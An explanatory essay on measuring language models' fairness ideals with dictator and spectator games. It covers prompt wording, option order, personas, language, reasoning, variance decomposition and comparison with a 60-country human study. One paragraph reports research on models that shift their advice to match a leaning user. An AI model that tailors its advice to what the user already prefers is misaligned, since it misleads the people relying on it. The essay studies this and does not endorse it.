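In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how wording affects models in a dictator game. The prompt gives the model 10 dollars to divide between itself and another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. They then tried eight system prompts, eight sums and eight units, changing one feature at a time. The eight models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

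Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people in this kind of game give away about 28 per cent on average. Models that departed from an equal split mostly gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B often kept more for itself. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split. Gemini's answers varied widely with small changes in wording, and it gave away far more when the prompt called the unit "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give away a smaller share.

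Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." had little effect on the models' choices. The much longer system prompt from DeepSeek's product made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. The published plots pool the ten wordings with the ten repetitions, so a wide spread could come from differences between wordings or between repetitions.

These results show that wording can change how a model divides money, and that it affects some models much less than others. They are weak evidence about fairness ideals, because nobody had earned the 10 dollars. A model that gives away 8 of its own 10 dollars may be playing the role of an assistant that has no use for money. A spectator has no money of its own to give, so a system prompt that makes a model more generous as a dictator might not change its choices as a spectator.

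### Order, labels and words

The order and labels of the options can affect a model's choice, but studies disagree about the direction. *GYROval* reviews one study in which 43 models favoured the label "A" even when the order was random, and another that found a preference for the option listed last. The direction can also reverse within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, and towards the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Order effects in the other models were mostly small.

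Balancing the order of the options helps limit position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) rotated ten options through ten positions and found a negligible link between position and choice across 17 models. Because that result pools the models, one model's preference for the top of the list could cancel another's for the bottom. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a harmless-looking change to the prompt can strengthen or weaken such biases. Researchers should therefore balance the order within every wording and check each model separately.

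Rewording a question may change a model's answers less than changing the text around it. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and varied four parts of the prompt without changing their meaning. Changing the option symbols, for example from 1–5 to A–E, or the task instructions generally changed the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, so the effects may be smaller in current leading models.

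The name for the transfer is another kind of frame. Calling it a "bonus" for worker B suggests that B did something to deserve it, and "compensation" suggests that somebody wronged B. A "tax" on worker A suggests a public claim on A's winnings. The sample prompt uses "move" to avoid these implications. The closest evidence on models comes from Han and colleagues, who found that models approved of fewer shares when asked whether a pirate's share was "fair" instead of "acceptable", though the advanced reasoning models changed less.

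### Picking, composing and advising

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models make five decisions in economic games, including the dictator game. The models either wrote a number or picked one of 21 options. The answer format significantly changed the average choice in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. The models Hosseini and Khanna tested also chose different allocations when picking from a list than when writing their own.

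Wang and colleagues recommend open answers wherever the task allows them. But Almås and colleagues' spectators picked from a list, so the list is still better for comparing a model with them. The researcher can run the open version as a separate check.

A model that divides the money one way may advise a user to divide it differently. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first forces a model to pick a side in a dispute, then presents it with a user who leans one way and wants help deciding. The outcomes range from "conviction", where the model argues for its own side regardless, to "compliance", where it adopts the user's. Models from different companies differ widely on this scale. The same method would work for the manager with two salespeople. If a model favours the better performer as a spectator but recommends equal bonuses to any manager who leans that way, its spectator type predicts its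 advice poorly.

Wording can also change what the question is about. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents the same dilemma with three questions: whether an action is right, what people would do, and whether the model does it. In the spectator task, these become "Which division is fair?", "Which division would most people choose?" and "Which division do you choose?" If the model's third answer matches its second but not its first, it is probably predicting popular behaviour instead of applying an ideal of its own.

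People might also want a model to divide money differently from how a person would. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every whole-pound split of 10 pounds in a dictator game, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated the same splits made by a language model to which that person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their ratings reflect what they thought the social norm was.

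The equal split received the highest rating in both groups. But participants rated 8 of the 11 splits lower when a model made them, including the equal split, which was rated 0.20 points lower. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. They considered rejection by a model at least as appropriate as rejection by a person.

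People in these experiments seem to hold models to the same standard as humans, but they are less comfortable with a model making the split. This gives developers little reason to train a separate fairness ideal for machines, although the model in these experiments acted for someone with a stake in the split, and the money did not come from anyone's luck or merit.

### Personas, languages and reasoning

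Researchers who tell a model to answer as a nurse or a Norwegian are asking for that person's choice. Wang and colleagues found that personas changed decisions significantly in 35.7 per cent of their tests. Occupational personas did so in 48.3 per cent of tests, and personas based on gender, age, education or ethnicity did so in 26.3 per cent.

Such changes can follow patterns found in people. In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), the correlations between the strength of assigned personality traits and giving in a dictator game had the same rank order as in human studies, and emotionality had little effect. This suggests that the model has learned how people's personalities relate to their giving, which is different from having a fairness ideal. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) explicitly asks for other people's choices by telling the model to answer as "a representative member" of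 a tribe. Leaving personas out is better for eliciting the model's own fairness ideal.

The user's identity can influence a model without any such instruction. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that two models rated the same acts differently depending on which of twenty roles the conversation implied the user had. A researcher can test this with the bonus case by asking the same question as the manager, as the higher-selling salesperson and as the lower-selling one. An impartial adviser should recommend the same division to all three.

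The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version of the prompt, the second player's earnings differed significantly between languages (p = 0.004), while the first player's did not (p = 0.09). Translation can also change the facts of the case. The German verb "verdienen" means both "to earn" and "to deserve", so a literal translation of "worker A earned 6 dollars" may imply that A deserves the money. A second translator can help catch such problems by translating the prompt back into English, but only if they look for double meanings.

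Letting a model reason before it chooses has mixed effects. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that reasoning made choices more consistent, for example in ranking options without contradictions, but also more sensitive to prompts that told the model to feel an emotion. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models contributed less than other models in public goods games, where each player gains by keeping money that would benefit the group more if contributed.

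Better understanding may explain part of that difference. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is in everyone's own interest. The reasoning models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models. A model that understands payoffs better will also identify when keeping the money earns it more. Spectators cannot profit from their choice, so lower contributions in a public goods game do not predict how reasoning affects redistribution. Measuring that effect requires running the spectator task with reasoning on and off, preferably in the same model.

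### Noise, or a change in what is fair

Averaging over frames makes sense only if they all describe the same case. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, warns that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, and recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting any data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also requires the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay fixed across rewordings.

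For the spectator task, the test is whether the frame changes a fact on which at least one fairness ideal depends.

| Frame | Could it change what is fair? | Treatment in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Option order and labels | no | average over versions |
| "Bonus", "tax", "compensation" | yes, by suggesting a claim | state the facts, then compare |
| Picking or composing | no, if the same divisions are possible | report separately |
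| Deciding or advising | possibly, if the user's wishes count | report separately |
| Persona | it asks for someone else's view | leave out |
| Language | only if the translation changes a fact | check, then average |
| Reasoning on or off | no, but the model may understand more | report separately |

A researcher can test whether a word affects a model's choice by implying a fact. Suppose a model gives worker B 3 dollars when the prompt says "move" and 5 when it says "compensation". The researcher then adds to both versions that the lottery was honest and that nobody owes B anything. If the gap disappears, the model had inferred from "compensation" that B was wronged, and its ideal may be the same in both versions. If the gap remains, the word itself is influencing the choice.

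### Splitting the variance

Once the frames describe the same case, the researcher can divide the variation in implemented Gini into its sources:

Gini = overall average + treatment + frame + (treatment × frame) + run

The treatment term is the difference between the Luck and Merit treatments. The frame term covers wordings that raise or lower the Gini equally in both treatments, and the product term covers wordings that change the merit effect itself. The remaining variation is between runs of the same prompt.

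Here are invented average Ginis for two models under four frames, with equal numbers of runs. In each run, the model either splits everything equally or leaves it all with worker A. This is a simplification, but in the money game of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, all but one of the models' transfers were either nothing or exactly half.

| Frame | Model X: Luck | Model X: Merit | Model Y: Luck | Model Y: Merit |
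|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Both models have an average merit effect of 0.40, but the variance splits differently:

| Source | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Frame | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Treatment × frame | 0% | 20.6% |
| Run | 76.9% | 61.0% |

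The large run component is the least worrying because it averages out over more runs, but more runs don't reduce the variation between frames. Model Y's merit effect is 0.65 in three frames and −0.35 in the fourth, a standard deviation of 0.5. If the four frames are a random sample of possible wordings, the standard error of the average effect is 0.5/√4, or 0.25, even with unlimited runs. Using sixteen frames with the same spread would halve the standard error.

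Kishore illustrates the same point with simulated ratings by language models. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93 out of 1. Counting differences between prompts and models as error reduced it to 0.74. Running one prompt five times on one model raised that figure only to 0.78, whereas running two prompts once on each of two models raised it to 0.88.

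The size of the frame component varies greatly in real data. Messing found that prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in a safety benchmark, while the choice of model as judge accounted for 43.8 per cent. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave value surveys to 12 models and compared the variation within each model, across wordings and repeated runs, with the differences between models. The variation within a model exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model. Only a small pilot can show which pattern holds for the spectator task.

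The variance split doesn't establish the model's type, so the researcher should also estimate type shares within each frame. A reasonable rule, fixed in advance, is to use at least ten equivalent frames and report a type only if it has the largest share in at least three quarters of them. In the invented example, Model Y is 65 per cent meritocratic in three of the four frames. If the meritocratic type also had the largest share in at least three quarters of ten frames, the researcher would report Model Y as meritocratic and list the exceptions.

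Model X would get no label. Its meritocratic share is 40 per cent in every frame, but from frame 1 to frame 4 its egalitarian share falls from 60 to 30 per cent and its libertarian share rises from 0 to 30 per cent. So a frame that makes leaving the money alone more attractive in both treatments can turn apparent egalitarians into apparent libertarians without changing the merit effect.

### No stable ideal, or one that responds to context

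Telle and Tjøtta leave open whether their spectators' preferences were unstable or whether the choices did not directly express underlying preferences. They also offer a more favourable reading, based on Adam Smith, in which the proper action depends on the situation. Taking money from a winner who accepted a fair gamble breaks one norm, but leaving the loser with nothing after equal work breaks another. The extra question may have signalled to spectators that not interfering was a respectable choice.

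The spectators' explanations give this reading some support. About 11 per cent of the baseline group cited only the rules of the game or their right to interfere, compared with about a third of the group with the extra question. The gap is smaller if the counts include people who cited both rules and outcomes: 23 or 27 per cent of the baseline group, depending on the coder, against 34 or 37 per cent. The spectators wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. Both groups knew that the workers had accepted the gamble, so if the fair division depends only on facts about the workers, it was the same for both groups, and at least some of the spectators departed from it because of the screen they saw.

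Han and colleagues found that models changed their fairness criterion between accepting a share and swapping it. They argue that these are different decisions, so the change need not be a sign of instability. That argument does not apply to the difference in results between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" in the dictator game, because no idea of fairness depends on the abbreviation.

If a model's fairness ideal depends on context, the same reason should affect its choices in the same way however the prompt expresses it. Suppose a model leaves more money with the lottery winner when the prompt calls the lottery "a gamble that both workers accepted". If consent is the reason, the model should do the same when the prompt describes the consent in other words or in another language. It should also share more with the loser when the prompt says that the loser had no choice about taking part. If the effect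 depends on the word "gamble" instead, an employee could get a smaller bonus because of how a manager phrased the question to the model.

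## Comparing a model with people in sixty countries

A model's type shares are easier to interpret next to those of people who faced the same choice. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest collection of such choices, from a spectator experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in September 2026.

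### One choice each, from a shorter list

The researchers added the experiment to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, an international opinion survey. According to draft slides for *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), at least 1,000 people took part in each country, with about 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. Each spectator made one decision about a real pair of workers, in the Luck, Merit or Efficiency treatment. Worker A started with 6 dollars, which the researchers converted into a sum with the same purchasing power in the spectator's country.

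American and Norwegian spectators had chosen from seven divisions in the earlier study. This time the list had three, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* sets out in full:

| | Leave it | Move some | Equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and Merit (dollars for A and B) | 6 and 0 | 4.50 and 1.50 | 3 and 3 |
| Efficiency (dollars for A and B) | 6 and 0 | 3.60 and 1.20 | 2 and 2 |
| Implemented Gini | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

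The average implemented Gini was 0.366 in Luck, 0.678 in Merit and 0.417 in Efficiency. The merit effect was therefore 0.312, about six times the effect of making redistribution costly. The 85 per cent merit effect often quoted in news reports is the relative rise in the Gini, not the percentage of people who supported unequal pay, as Mercer (2026) points out in *Merit or luck?*.

For the 60 countries, Almås and colleagues use the looser definition of libertarians from their 2022 review, which includes everyone who leaves the lottery winner ahead by any amount. A weak meritocrat who leaves a lottery winner with 4.50 dollars therefore adds to the libertarian share. The formulas for egalitarians and meritocrats stay the same. There is no "other" group, since nobody could put worker A behind.

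Worldwide, 37 per cent of people were meritocrats, 37 per cent libertarians and 27 per cent egalitarians, according to Rutar (2026), who summarises the published article in *The world's inequality paradox*. The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. Canada had the largest share of meritocrats (70 per cent), followed by Australia (68) and Italy (65). China had the largest share of libertarians (71 per cent), followed by Vietnam (64) and Uganda (63).

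The draft slides rank all 60 countries by the inequality that their spectators left. Some positions may have shifted in the final analysis, but the contrasts between these four are large:

| Rank among 60 countries (1 = lowest) | Gini in Luck | Gini in Merit | Merit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

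Norwegians accepted the least inequality after a lottery, and the Chinese accepted the most. Americans ranked near the middle after a lottery but near the top when performance had decided the earnings. The cause of the inequality had the least effect on how much people accepted in India and China.

Norway and the United States both rank high for the merit effect here, so their effects were almost certainly larger than the 0.152 and 0.195 from the earlier study. The shorter list may be part of the reason, because someone who would like to leave the better performer with 4 of the 6 dollars, a Gini of 0.33, now has to choose between 0.5 and 0. The survey and the year also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the list contributed.

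Meritocrats are more common in richer countries. Their share has a correlation of 0.62 (standard error 0.10) with the logarithm of national income per head, a scale on which a rise from 2,000 to 4,000 dollars counts as much as one from 20,000 to 40,000. Income therefore accounts for a little over a third of the variation between countries (0.62² ≈ 0.38). Almås and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Meritocratic institutions may help a country grow, and people who live under them may come to see them as fair. Rutar reports that the share of meritocrats also rises with individualism, by 40 percentage points from the most collectivist country to the most individualist one, while the share of libertarians falls by 30. Because the three shares add up to 100%, the egalitarian share must fall by about 10 points.

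### Giving a model the same choice

To compare a model with these people, the researcher should offer it the same three divisions and include only one treatment in each run. The American version again listed leaving the earnings unchanged as a separate first option, so the researcher should keep that layout for the comparison and test a plain list separately.

The researcher should take the sum of money from the questionnaire used in the country being compared. Converting 6 dollars into rupees at the market exchange rate would give a sum that buys much more in India than 6 dollars buys in the United States. The researcher should also apply the same classification rule to the model and the people. If the invented model from the 200-run example gives equivalent answers to the shorter list, the newer rule counts its 4 per cent of "other" runs as libertarian, which raises the libertarian share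 to 10 per cent.

### The distance between two sets of type shares

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ × Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k is the model's share of type k and q_k is the country's. The result is the percentage of the model's runs that would have to change type for the shares to match. The formula halves the sum because each change lowers one share and raises another. With the American and Norwegian shares from the earlier study, the calculation is:

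| | Model | United States | Difference | Norway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 10 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 35.6 | 25.6 |
| Meritocratic | 80 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Libertarian | 6 | 29.4 | 23.4 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| Other | 4 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| **Distance** | | | **42.5** | | **37.5** |

The model is closer to Norway than to the United States, but it is further from both countries than they are from each other. The same formula puts the two countries 25 points apart.

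Even the order of the two countries is doubtful. Meritocrats are the only type more common in the model than in either country, so the model's distance from each country equals the gap in the meritocratic share. The model is therefore closer to Norway only because Norway's share of meritocrats was 5 percentage points higher than that of the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant.

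Harrs and Sterba had another sample of 1,975 Americans make both a Luck and a Merit choice and classified them individually. They found 11.9 per cent egalitarians, 49.7 per cent meritocrats, 5.3 per cent libertarians and 33.1 per cent others. The invented model is 31 points from these Americans, closer than it is to the Norwegians, which reverses the earlier order. The two American samples are 28 points apart, slightly further than the United States and Norway were in the earlier study. The choice of method can therefore change the results as much as the choice of country.

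Chance also adds to the distance. If researchers surveyed the same American population twice, with about 333 people per treatment each time, the two sets of shares would differ by almost 5 points on average. So a distance of 5 points from a country is about as good a match as a survey of this size can show.

With the newer rule, a researcher can compare the model with countries from the larger study:

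| Compared with | Largest type | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 70% meritocratic | 10 to 20 |
| Italy | 65% meritocratic | 15 to 25 |
| World | 37% meritocratic, 37% libertarian | about 43 |
| China | 71% libertarian | 61 to 80 |

The ranges cover every possible split of the rest of a country's population between the other two types. This model resembles Canadians far more than it resembles the world as a whole, which a comparison with only the United States and Norway would not have shown.

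### Matches and mismatches that mislead

Average Ginis are a poor substitute for type shares. Americans and the Chinese ranked 57th and 58th for the inequality they left when performance had decided the earnings, but 28th and 60th after a lottery. Averaging over treatments can hide even more. Suppose one population is half egalitarian and half libertarian, and another consists entirely of meritocrats who think that the better performer deserves everything. The first leaves an average Gini of 0.5 in both Luck and Merit, while the second leaves 0 in Luck and 1 in Merit. Both average 0.5 over the two treatments, although their type shares are 100 points apart.

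Harrs and Sterba found a related problem using simulated data. Researchers sometimes measure each spectator's fairness views by the Gini that the spectator leaves, and correlate it with the spectator's opinions on policy. The more meritocrats a sample contains, the closer this correlation gets to zero, because a meritocrat's Gini depends mostly on which treatment they happened to see.

The distance also depends on both which ideal a model tends to apply and how consistently it applies it. A model that followed the meritocratic ideal in every run would always agree with the largest group of Canadians, but it would still be 30 points from Canada. It would be 57.5 points from Norway. A model that always applies the same ideal cannot come close to a country whose people disagree. A report should therefore give the most common type alongside the distance.

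A small distance can be just as misleading, since a model's runs may vary for reasons unrelated to disagreement between people. Suppose 37 per cent of a model's runs are meritocratic, 37 per cent libertarian and 27 per cent egalitarian, matching the worldwide shares. If its choices are libertarian whenever the unequal division is listed first and egalitarian whenever the equal one is, the match is a coincidence produced by the layouts. The researcher can detect this by calculating the shares separately for each layout.

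Translation creates a different problem. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers behind the 60-country study, notes that people in different countries may interpret "luck" differently, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this may see a lottery win as fate or a blessing and therefore choose not to redistribute it. With a model, a researcher can write one prompt that describes the mechanism ("a computer picked one of the two workers at random") and another that uses the local word for luck, then compare the answers. If they differ, the word carries some further meaning for the model.

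The label "libertarian" can cover different views, as results from China show. In a separate survey, also reported by Science Norway, researchers classified 20 per cent of Chinese respondents as libertarians, meaning people who think the government should not redistribute income at all. The researchers found this share surprisingly large, but it is far below 71 per cent. Someone can leave a lottery prize alone in an experiment and still want the government to tax the rich.

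Differences between countries in people's reluctance to intervene also threaten comparisons. Belguise and colleagues found this reluctance among Chinese students, who changed the split more often when it started at 12 and 0 than when it started at 7 and 5. Strict libertarians would have left both splits alone, so the students seem to have weighed their discomfort at intervening against the unfairness of the starting split. A model that matches China's type shares might share this reluctance, hold a libertarian ideal, or do neither.

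### Asking a model to answer for each country

A researcher can also have the model answer a survey as simulated people from each of the 60 countries. As with any persona, this tests what the model has learned about other people. Each prompt might give one imagined respondent's country, age, sex and region, followed by the Luck or Merit case. After simulating several hundred respondents per country, the researcher calculates the share of each fairness type and how far these shares are from the real ones.

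A baseline for these distances is a forecast that uses the worldwide shares for every country. It would be off by about 33 points for Canada and 34 for China. A model that had learned only a stereotype, in which all Canadians are meritocrats and all Chinese respondents are libertarians, would be off by 30 and 29 points, only slightly better than the baseline. To do much better, the model has to reproduce disagreement within countries as well as the differences between them.

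Language and country should vary separately, because the language of a prompt can change a model's choices by itself. Take Norway and China, with prompts in Norwegian and Chinese:

| | Prompt in Norwegian | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent from Norway | matched | crossed |
| Respondent from China | crossed | matched |
| No country given | language alone | language alone |

If the simulated Norwegians and Chinese differ only in the matched cells, the researcher can't tell whether the country or the language causes the difference. The crossed cells separate the two effects. The last row matters most for ordinary use, because a person who asks for advice in Norwegian rarely adds that they are Norwegian.

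A good match might also come from memorized results. The 2022 review includes a chart of the type shares in all 60 countries, and the working paper has been public since March 2025. A model may have been trained on text saying that Norwegians dislike inequality from luck, yet be unable to predict anything new about them. The researcher can test this by using cases the published study did not include, such as a starting split of 7 and 5 dollars, and collecting new answers from people in a few countries for comparison.

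### Do the types predict views on policy?

Fairness types matter partly because they are related to government policy as well as to what people do with 6 dollars in an experiment. Almås and colleagues found that fairness views and beliefs about the causes of inequality both help to explain how much different countries' governments redistribute, while concern about the cost of redistribution matters less. These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways.

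Harrs and Sterba provide better evidence because they know each person's type. They asked their American participants about policies such as universal health care and higher unemployment benefits during the coronavirus pandemic. Egalitarians supported redistribution 0.88 standard deviations more strongly than libertarians. The gap between the lowest and highest income brackets was 0.46. The gap between the types was still 0.53 after the researchers adjusted for income, other personal characteristics and beliefs about inequality.

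On average, meritocrats' support for redistribution fell between that of egalitarians and libertarians, but meritocrats disagreed with one another about as much as egalitarians disagreed with libertarians. Those who believed that inequality in the United States comes mainly from luck supported redistribution as much as egalitarians did, while those who believed it comes mainly from merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. The same patterns appeared among rich and poor participants, among Biden and Trump voters, and among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium. Some of these surveys used hypothetical choices and others used paid ones. This is further reason to think that hypothetical choices can measure people's fairness ideals.

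A researcher would need many language models to repeat this test, because each model counts as one observation. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.88 standard deviations requires about 20 egalitarian and 20 libertarian models. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the number needed is higher, and it may be impossible to find 20 libertarian models.

The meritocratic pattern is easier to test because the researcher can assign the beliefs. Harrs and Sterba describe a voter's preferred tax rate with a simple equation:

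preferred tax = (average income − own income) / γ + m

The first part is self-interest, which matters less as γ (gamma), the weight on fairness, grows. The second part, m, is the tax rate the voter considers fair. A model has no income to protect, so only m remains. The researcher can describe two invented countries with the same incomes, one where they depend mostly on inheritance and chance and one where they depend mostly on work, and ask the model to choose a tax rate for each. If the spectator task has identified the model's ideal correctly, a meritocratic model should choose a much higher rate for the first country, while an egalitarian or libertarian model should choose similar rates for both.

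The tax question should be asked in a separate conversation from the spectator task, so that the model can't repeat its earlier reasoning. The question should ask for a number, because developers train many models to avoid taking sides on political questions, and a neutral essay would reveal little about any ideal. The prompt should also say that taxes do not affect how much people work. Otherwise a model might choose a lower rate in the second country to avoid discouraging effort, which would look like a meritocratic ideal.

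### Which people, if any, should a model resemble?

The distance describes how much a model differs from a population. It works as a score only if the model ought to resemble that population, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should.

One proposal is for the model to match the fairness views of the user's country. A Norwegian manager would then get advice that Norwegian employees are likely to accept, and no company abroad would decide what counts as fair in Norway. But people within a country disagree about fairness. If the model applied each ideal as often as Norwegians hold it, it would give about a third of managers, chosen at random, egalitarian advice and most of the others meritocratic advice. If it always followed the largest group, it would ignore the views of more than half of Norwegians. A firm with offices in Oslo and Shanghai would also have to explain why the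 model treats the same lucky sale differently in the two cities.

Matching the world avoids drawing lines between countries, but no type has a worldwide majority. One way to choose is to take a vote on each case instead of on the ideals:

| | Split equally after a lottery | Favour the better performer | Rule that the majorities imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 63% | about 73% | meritocratic |
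| United States (earlier study) | 53.5% | about 84% | meritocratic |
| Norway (earlier study) | 78.4% | about 64% | meritocratic |
| China | about 29% | at least 71% | libertarian |

Only 37 per cent of people in the world are meritocrats, but the majority choices together follow the meritocratic ideal because egalitarians also split a lottery prize and libertarians also reward performance. The invented model's type shares differ from the world's by 43 points, yet it would make the world's majority choice in 90 per cent of its runs in both treatments. Whether it is a good match depends on whether the target is the range of people's views or the decision most people would make. The majority view is not right just because most people hold it, and using it as the target would override the Chinese majority's view on lotteries.

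Others think developers should choose one ideal and defend it with arguments, because popularity does not make a division fair. Research on where fairness views come from gives this position some support. In their review, Almås and colleagues describe a study in which people who had been unemployed became less willing to respect what others had earned, and a randomised trial in which children who attended preschool became more egalitarian. A population's type shares partly reflect such experiences, and it is hard to see why a model should copy those shares. But philosophers have long defended all three ideals without agreeing, and a developer that picked one would apply it to millions of people who had no say in the choice.

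The remaining option is to explain the ideals and let people decide. The model could show the manager with two salespeople which bonuses follow from each ideal. It could also help with the facts, which may matter more. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises an article in which Alexander Cappelen and Tungodden argue that people who share the meritocratic ideal still disagree about redistribution because they disagree about what causes inequality. An estimate of how much the district contributed to sales may therefore help two meritocratic managers more than a theory of fairness would.

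A model that explains the options can still influence the choice, because it decides which ones to mention, in what order and under what names. A single extra question changed what many human spectators did. Explaining the options also doesn't help when software has to divide the money with nobody there to ask, for example when it allocates thousands of small grants overnight. Somebody then has to choose the rule in advance, and the organisation that pays the grants is better placed to do so than the model's developer, because applicants know who it is and can complain to it.

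For advice to individuals, explaining the options seems the most defensible of the four policies, because it does not require anyone to settle which ideal is correct or whose population counts. A model that follows this policy does not need to resemble any country. Researchers should instead measure whether it describes each ideal accurately, and whether managers who start out with different ideals still hold them after talking to it, unless they have learned something new about the case.
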